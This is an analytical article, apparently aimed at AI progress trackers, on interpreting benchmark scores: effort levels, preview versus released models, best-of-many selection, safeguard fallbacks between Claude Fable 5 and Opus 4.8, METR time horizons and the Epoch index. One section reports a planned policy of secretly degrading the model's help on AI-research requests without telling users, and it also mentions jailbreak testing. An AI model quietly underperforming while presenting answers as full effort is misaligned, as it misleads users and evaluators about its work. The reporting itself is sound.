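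Maximum effort was unexpectedly the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. "None" also beat "low" by almost 18 points in the Standard harness. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so the table doesn't show how much of that gap is due to chance. The same is true of the 1.3-point lead of "high" over "max" in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score from "high", but picking the best of six runs tends to favour a lucky one.

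Higher effort usually does cost more, and then the ranking of two models can depend on the budget. ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, lists these results from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when GPT-6.2 came out:

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.3 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.1 | $4.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.6 | $26.54 |

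Someone willing to pay $27 a task would choose Fable 5.2, whose result is 2.5 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's but costs more than six times as much. With a limit of $5 a task, the same person would choose Astra, and with a limit of $2, they could afford only Sol's result.

Fable's lead also depends on its effort level. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Fable leads only at "max" and ties with Astra at about 62 at "xhigh", one level down. Astra still scored higher than any cheaper option. In its launch charts, OpenAI put Fable's expensive maximum setting beside its own cheaper models. The numbers were real, but Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI had selected charts that made its models look good.

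The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, so a price list would not have shown these differences. OpenAI says both GPT-6.2 models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Trackers therefore have to measure cost during the test.

### Scores from models that customers could not use

Developers sometimes publish a score under a product's name before the product is final. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize tested that version on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% when it generated six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had also trained it on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

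The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. In an analysis published on 22 April, ARC Prize reported that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize could not report a reliable score at high effort because too many runs failed to finish. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had tuned the released model for chat and product use, and that this model used less computation than the preview.

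A chart that used the December score for "o3" would therefore have overstated what customers could buy in April by at least 22 points, the gap between the preview's cheaper setting and the released model at medium effort. The preview was still useful evidence of what was coming. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for the released GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 a puzzle. It estimated that the o3 preview had cost about $4,500 a puzzle at its highest setting. The preview showed roughly a year early what OpenAI could do by spending heavily, so a tracker should keep the result but list it separately from released models.

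ARC Prize now labels some results "preview". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that these are unofficial and may rest on incomplete testing.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused more anger, partly because the difference was harder to notice. When Meta released the model's weights in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, enough for second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, which it had not released. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

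Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants", that this one was optimized for chat, and that it had released the open version for developers to adapt. A Meta executive also denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. Meta had disclosed the variant, but it didn't explain in its reply why the launch material for the released model included a score from a different version.

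Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, argued that the problem went beyond one model. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Providers could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the expected result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has the same true score $\mu$, and chance moves the measured score up or down with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected best score among $n$ variants is

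$$E[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma$$

where $c_n$ grows with the number of variants. For normally distributed errors it is about 1.5 for ten variants and 2.0 for 27. If $\sigma$ were 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it was. Real variants also differ, so a developer can find one whose style voters happen to like. New votes after release would correct for luck, but they wouldn't remove that advantage.

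The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train models on this data to win more of Arena's votes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. However, the effect of picking the best variant follows from simple statistics.

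Arena disputed parts of the analysis, saying that all providers could submit models for testing and that the process was not unfair just because one company chose to submit more. It also saw no reason to publish scores for models the public could not use. That last point is reasonable for a ranking that helps people choose a product, but withholding those scores leaves readers unable to tell whether a published score belongs to the only version tested or the best of 27. The policy Arena published in 2025 still let providers test unreleased models anonymously, but the public leaderboard was for models available through open weights, an API or a public service. After the Llama dispute, Arena also promised to update its rules to make evaluations fairer and more reproducible.

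### What a published score should state

Readers need at least six pieces of information to interpret a score:

- **Snapshot:** the exact identifier, and whether customers can use that version.
- **Effort:** the level and any special mode, including the number of agents working in parallel.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the tools it offers and what it lets the model remember, along with any fallback to another model.
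- **Limit:** the most tokens or money the model could use, and how the tester scored unfinished tasks.
- **Attempts:** the number of runs, whether the score is an average or the best of them, and how the tester treated cheating.
- **Tester:** who ran the test, since developers and outsiders often choose different settings.

ARC Prize meets much of this standard. For each model, it publishes a configuration with the name, effort levels and token limits. It also declares any tools, reports the result of a single run and posts replays of ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra's headline result could therefore appear as the snapshot's identifier followed by "high effort, Provider Adapter harness, one run, $18,817, tested by ARC Prize: 99.9%".

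The cost limit is less clear. ARC Prize's policy caps each official run at $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than $17,000. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* had already reported that Claude Opus 4.8 went over the limit while playing 55 games, and that ARC Prize would set a firm maximum for each game. If testers enforce a limit for one model and waive it for another, the second model has more chances to finish. A published score should therefore include both the official limit and the amount the tester spent.

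## Scoring a model whose safeguards pass some questions to another model

Unlike effort levels and harnesses, which affect how well a model answers, a fallback sends some questions to a different model, so one benchmark score can combine answers from two models. Trackers encountered this problem on a large scale with Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model that approved users get as Claude Mythos 5.

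### One model in two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, or the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. It also planned a separate programme for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anyone reporting a score for Mythos 5 should therefore state which safeguards were active.

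What happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place and the app notified the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A tester working in an app should therefore start a new conversation for each question. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

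By default, Anthropic's API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason instead of an answer. Customers who want a fallback model have to turn it on. The blocked request still returns the code 200, which normally means success, so test software that looks only for error codes could record a refusal as a wrong answer.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application, switched to Opus 4.8 automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log event. Testers who used Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

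### How often fallback happened

Anthropic's early data showed fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Testers mostly saw higher fallback rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback turned on. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, ran its own suite.

| Model and unit | Share flagged | Who reported it |
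|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, sessions in ordinary use | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, tasks in the Intelligence Index | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5, tasks in GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5, questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5, tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | The test's evaluators |
| Fable 5, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Vals AI |
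| Fable 5.1, output tokens in the Intelligence Index | About 4% | Artificial Analysis |

The higher rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded came from science questions, which are much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. A session can also contain many requests, so a share of sessions and a share of test questions measure different things.

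The 4% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, uses yet another unit, the share of tokens. A short science answer counts as a whole task but uses far fewer tokens than a long coding job, so the fall from 8% of tasks to 4% of tokens does not show that fallback became half as common.

Some harmless-looking requests also triggered the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of how strict the filters were in the first days. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding test, so a score would include work by Opus 4.8 on every task.

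### How testers scored the results

Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's result. The blended score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first on the Intelligence Index and measures the product customers get with fallback turned on.

Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5, a blended score and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two were close, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 supplied the 37.6-point difference, which is about 40% of the correct answers in Fable 5's blended score.

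Agents' Last Exam scored the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from those where its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks involving Opus 4.8. Across all tasks, it was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

Those figures are not quite consistent. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of tasks, the two pass rates would average 21.0%, so the evaluators probably counted some tasks inconsistently. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% also does not isolate the effect of changing models, because the flagged tasks may have been harder. Comparing several models on the unflagged tasks is fairer, but it covers a narrower range of work than the original test.

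### What a blended score reveals about the stronger model

Suppose a product scores 90% on a test after passing 8% of the questions to a weaker model, which answers 80% of them correctly. The weaker model contributes 0.08 × 0.80, or 6.4 percentage points, of the score, and the stronger model contributes the other 83.6. If the tester counts every fallback as a failure, the product scores 83.6%.

Nobody knows how the stronger model would have done on the flagged questions. If it had failed them all, its own score would be 83.6%. If it had answered them all correctly, its score would be 91.6%. In general, let $B$ be the blended score, $f$ the share of questions that fell back and $w$ the weaker model's accuracy on them. The stronger model's own score $S$ on the whole test then satisfies

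$$B - fw \;\le\; S \;\le\; B - fw + f$$

The range is as wide as the fallback share, however good the weaker model is. A tracker can narrow it by assuming that the stronger model would have done at least as well as the weaker one on the flagged questions. In the example, the stronger model's score would then lie between 90% and 91.6%, and the blended score would be a slight underestimate. The assumption is often reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it on the flagged questions.

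The same calculation applies to Fable 5's 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, where 9% of questions fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored about 45% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the flagged questions, Fable 5's own score would be between about 49% and 58%. Fable 5 would have ranked first even at the bottom of that range, so its first place seems reliable.

On GPQA Diamond, the calculation barely narrows the range for Fable 5's own score, which could be anything from 55.6% to 93.2% or more. Opus 4.8 supplied 37.6 points, so at least 37.6% of the questions fell back to it.

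A developer can remove this uncertainty by publishing scores for both products. According to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), Anthropic first listed both in one benchmark table when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks had no cybersecurity content. Because the weights are identical, the gap directly measures how much the safeguards lowered the score on that test. Trackers who used only Fable 5.1 could not have made this comparison.

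Safety results can mix two models in the same way. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 did so against the fallback model. A tester who recorded those failures as Fable 5.1's would have attributed them to the wrong model.

The current generation keeps this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise says that Mythos differs only in having more permissive safeguards.

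Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's score of 65 under the label "Max, Default Fallback", so this is a blended score too. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is so narrow that, if a tester counted refusals as failures, even a small share of questions passed to the fallback model could decide which model ranks first.

### Why the gap matters most in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

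Anthropic blocks these subjects because it considers the underlying model dangerous on those topics, so public tests are least informative about the capabilities that governments and safety researchers most need to understand.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the flagged requests. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to refuse those requests instead of passing them on, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks. A chart of public scores would show no gain in hacking ability from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, even though the underlying model had made a large advance.

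The public also could not measure what Mythos 5 could do in biology. In one of Anthropic's tests, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

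Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the result helps explain Anthropic's caution. The company judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. An independent test would be especially valuable for such a close decision, but a tracker who gave Fable 5 similar tasks at launch would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

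The public score is still the right one for estimating what an ordinary customer can do while the safeguards hold. It is a poor guide to what approved users, Anthropic's staff or someone who stole the model could do. Anthropic thought a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biology capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority.

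*Claude's Benchmark Problems* observes that outsiders could not independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. That was true for trackers who depended on public access, but METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested the underlying model before release by arrangement with Anthropic, which described their findings in its system card.

### The dispute over undisclosed limits on AI research requests

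Anthropic first handled requests about frontier AI development differently from other flagged requests. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would reduce the quality of Fable 5's help without telling the user, rather than pass these requests to another model. It could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it ran, or making small changes to the weights through fine-tuning.

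The limits applied to work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

Many AI researchers were angry, mainly about the secrecy. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called the practice "shockingly hostile". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product but asked why it did not use a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the policy's aim as well. He argued that a company worried about the pace of AI development should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone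 else have it.

Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand users probing them for weaknesses, and that it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert thought the change resolved a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

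Anthropic confirmed the reversal in the system card's changelog for 11 June, where it wrote that it had replaced the initial safeguard with one that triggers a fallback to an Opus model. Its help page still lists a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks among the subjects that cause a visible switch. The revised card no longer contains the original description of the limits, so quotations such as Lambert's are useful evidence of what Anthropic first planned.

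For trackers, the secrecy was a more serious problem than the restriction. When a fallback is visible, a tester can count the flagged questions and calculate the range of possible scores. Under the original policy, a weakened answer would still have been labeled as Fable 5's, and the tester would not have known how many answers to exclude. Limits on 0.03% of traffic would hardly affect a general benchmark, but they could affect a large share of the tasks in a test of whether AI can build better AI. Forecasters, who care a great deal about that ability, should treat any such results from Fable 5's first days with suspicion.

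### Choosing which score to use

A blended score suits someone deciding whether to buy the product, if they will use it with fallback turned on. But a change of fallback model can change the score even if the main model stays the same. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable 5's flagged biology questions to Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, and this could raise Fable 5's biology score. Opus 4.8 still handled flagged questions about offensive cybersecurity.

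The classifiers have changed too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 itself then answered many more health and educational questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model. Science scores from before and after the update may therefore differ because of the classifiers alone, as with the coding scores from June and July. Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

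Counting refusals as failures measures how the API performs by default and gives a firm lower limit for the stronger model's score. But it can be badly misleading as a measure of knowledge. Fable 5 ranked 94th in graduate science mostly because Anthropic had chosen to block many of the questions. The score is still useful to a laboratory that needs to know how often the product will refuse its work.

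Testers can directly measure what the underlying model can do in the blocked subjects only if they have access without safeguards, as METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol. Apart from possible limits on publication, the main drawback is that only testers chosen by the developer can repeat the work. Anthropic now accepts applications for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, but these are for organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. A company that only wants to benchmark the model may not qualify, and some safeguards may stay active even for organisations that do.

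Anthropic argues that fallback allowed an earlier general release without exposing the most dangerous capabilities. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes the company's Dianne Penn describing the initial settings as "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That estimate is plausible, since the improved biology classifier arrived about two months after launch.

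Some evidence also supports the safety half of Anthropic's argument, that fallback made misuse harder. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards generally). But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and the Amazon findings that preceded Fable 5's suspension showed gaps in at least some of its safeguards. The evidence also cannot show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

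A release with fallbacks was much better for trackers than no release, because they could test Fable 5 directly in most subjects from its first day. Trackers should publish the blended score alongside the score that counts refusals as failures, and should report the fallback share for each subject and the name of the model that answered. For biology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity, readers should look first to results from vetted testers who used the model without the relevant safeguards.

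## Joining results into a series when models and tests change

A score labelled with its snapshot, settings and fallback model describes one system at one time. To see progress, a tracker has to compare scores from several years, during which both the models and the tests change. Testers replace tests that have become too easy, and developers withdraw the models that were tested on them. A model from 2023 and one from late 2026 may therefore have no test in common, and if the older one has been withdrawn, nobody can run the newer test on it.

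### Why old and new models often miss each other

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that the test no longer distinguishes between them. That score can be well below 100% because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, so a model that solved every sound problem would have scored only about 57%. Near the highest achievable score, a large advance in ability may add only a fraction of a point.

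Some tests saturate within a year. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company added the 2025 AIME to its Intelligence Index in August 2025 and removed it in January 2026, along with two older tests, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* noted that developers had long cited all three in their marketing. IFBench, a test of following instructions, stayed in the index for ten months. The company removed GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in September 2026.

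Developers retire models partly to free computing capacity for newer ones. They usually give a few months' notice. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API three months later, so the model was available there for less than five months. Anthropic's policy that year required at least 60 days' notice. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. This promise makes later access possible but does not entitle outsiders to it. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, it still offered the model through the API on request.

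Model retirement also affects testers' tools. Artificial Analysis graded one of its tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and another with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and had to choose new graders in the first half of 2026 because Google was withdrawing both models.

### How METR turns task results into hours

A series can outlast a test if its unit does not depend on that test. METR's time horizon, for example, is measured in hours of human work. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and defines the length of each of those tasks as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. These contractors have about five years' experience on average, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and work without the background knowledge an employee would have.

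METR then fits each model's success curve. If $t$ is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is its time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the matching formula for any other success rate $p$:

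$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Two models with the same time horizon can differ a good deal in reliability. If both have a horizon of four hours, a model with a $\beta$ of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, while a model with a $\beta$ of 0.5 reaches 80% only on 15-minute tasks.

METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't affect the old estimates. Changing the tasks does affect them, because length explains only part of what makes a task hard for a model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's original time horizon falls within that range, so a different selection of two-hour tasks could easily have given a different horizon.

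The calculation can also change. Until 3 March 2026, METR used a penalised regression, a method that pulls estimates towards preset values, instead of the plain best fit it had described. It corrected the mistake and updated its measurements. Anyone citing a time horizon therefore needs to give a date as well as the name of the task suite.

### The move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR replaced its original task suite in January 2026. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. If the revised tasks were all ones METR kept from the original suite, only 102 of the 228 were unchanged.

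METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had original estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that lets models use tools, and some models had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. These are the main changes METR reported, with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
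|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These models had not changed, but the estimates for the oldest ones fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

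METR summarised this as 20% more rapid progress, but that figure is the cut in the doubling time, which is 21% to the nearest percent. The growth rate, which is the inverse of the doubling time, rose by 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. On the old suite, the horizon multiplied by about 4.6 each year, and on the new one by about 6.9. Extending both rates for two years would give horizons that differ by a factor of more than two.

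METR also changed its test software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software, which lets readers separate the two effects. The horizons are again in minutes:

| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
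| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

The new software cut GPT-4o's horizon by about a third and o3's by 17% on the old tasks, but made almost no difference to any of the three models on the new tasks. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. That variation can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when only the software changed, yet METR found no statistically significant difference in the model's scores on individual tasks.

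The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak evidence that the two estimates agree. METR explains that the interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so track a slightly different trend. It still considers the new suite an improvement, which seems right given the additional long tasks, but the 131-day figure is best read as a new series and not as evidence that progress sped up in January.

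### The stitched trend and the 16-hour ceiling

METR joined the two series to cover the whole period from 2019. It kept the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used the new ones for later models. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original trend, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

The two lines agree partly because they start from the same three estimates. Nobody knows how those early models would do on the new suite. If their horizons fell as GPT-4's did, growth over the full period would look faster. The choice of starting date affects the measured growth rate more than joining the old and new estimates does. On the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

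Models also quickly reached the limit of what Time Horizon 1.1 could reliably measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a month after the launch, described the suite as nearly saturated. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, giving no new reason to trust measurements at the upper end. In August, METR still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as its current suite.

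Long tasks are the main difficulty. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, argues that a model can gain a lot by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting. Adding long tasks reduces this problem. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times the estimate on the new one, which has more long tasks.

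A contributor to another forum discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, doubts that the original method will always be worth maintaining, because most jobs that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained. Alternatives mentioned there include having AI judges estimate task lengths and observing how people use AI in real work. But many of the new measures would not be in human hours, so METR would lose the unit that connects GPT-2 to current models.

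### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not depend on any one test. It uses a statistical method that educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model $m$ should get on a test $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better, while WeirdML is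 informative over a wider range.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, without using release dates, developers' names or computing power. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them.

In September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 tests. Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, but GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were both less than a point behind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score was 159.3 to 165.8.

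Three of Epoch's rules affect how well the index connects models:

- **A minimum of four scores.** Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four results. By December it had made this stricter, so that four of the scores must lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment for guessing and faulty questions.
- **The highest score across settings.** Because Epoch picks the best setting separately for each test, a model's index score may combine settings that no customer would use together.
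- **Merging only same-name, same-day releases.** The three dated versions of GPT-4o have separate entries, at 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4, so an update cannot quietly raise the score of an older version.

The stricter minimum can delay Epoch's placement of very strong new models. If such a model scores above 90% on most existing tests, Epoch has to wait for results on harder ones.

The index also has the weaknesses of its data. Fourteen of the 59 tests, including older ones such as MMLU and GSM8K, use scores reported by developers. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best results and can train models to do well on particular tests. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the first problem more than the second. Because the index treats capability as a single quantity, a model that is excellent in one field and mediocre elsewhere may also get a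 low score.

Because Epoch fits everything together, new results can change the scores of old models. An earlier Epoch AI table, covering models up to December 2025, differs from the September 2026 one:

| Model | Earlier fit | September 2026 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | 146.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 |

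Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first fit and slightly behind it in the second. Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points between the two fits, which is about two months of progress at the frontier rate of 14 points a year. A tracker should download the whole table again for each analysis, because adding this month's new model to last year's list would mix two scales.

The index and METR's time horizon sometimes show different rates of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling about every 130 days, slower than METR's 89 days for models since 2024. The conversion was only approximate. The two series are also not independent checks on each other, because Epoch includes METR's time horizons among its 59 tests.

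### How one shared model links two tests

This method can compare models that never took the same test. For example, suppose models A and B took the old test, models B and C took the new one, and both tests have a slope of one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | Not taken | 50% |

With a slope of one, the formula can be rearranged to give a model's distance from a test as $\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$, where $s$ is the score. A scored 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. B scored 88%, and $\ln(0.88/0.12)$ is about 2, so B is about two units above both the old test and A. B scored 12% on the new test, so it is about two units below that test's difficulty. C scored 50% on the new test, so it is level with that test and about two units above B. C is therefore about four units above A.

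Without B, the scores show only that A is level with the old test and C is level with the new one. Both scores would be the same whether the new test was four units harder than the old one, ten units harder, or easier. More testing of C on the new test would not help. Someone has to find a model that took both tests, or give one of the tests to another model.

The result also depends heavily on B's exact scores and on the assumption about slopes. If B had scored 98% on the old test instead of 88%, it would have been 3.9 units above A, and the total gap would have been almost six units. Raising a score from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 units, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. A couple of faulty questions can therefore distort the comparison when scores are close to 100%, which is a good reason for Epoch to want scores between 10% and 90%.

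If the new test's slope were 0.5, B's score of 12% would put B four units below the test's difficulty, and C would be six units above A. Trackers can't work out the slope from one linking model, because it could get the same score on a much harder test with a shallow slope as on a slightly harder test with a steep one. They need several linking models of different strengths.

### Nine versions of the Artificial Analysis index in one year

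Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 in June 2026 and at 62 in September, but it had changed its index in between. It used nine versions of the index during 2026, from v4.0 in January to v5.0.1 in November, and introduced four of them in September.

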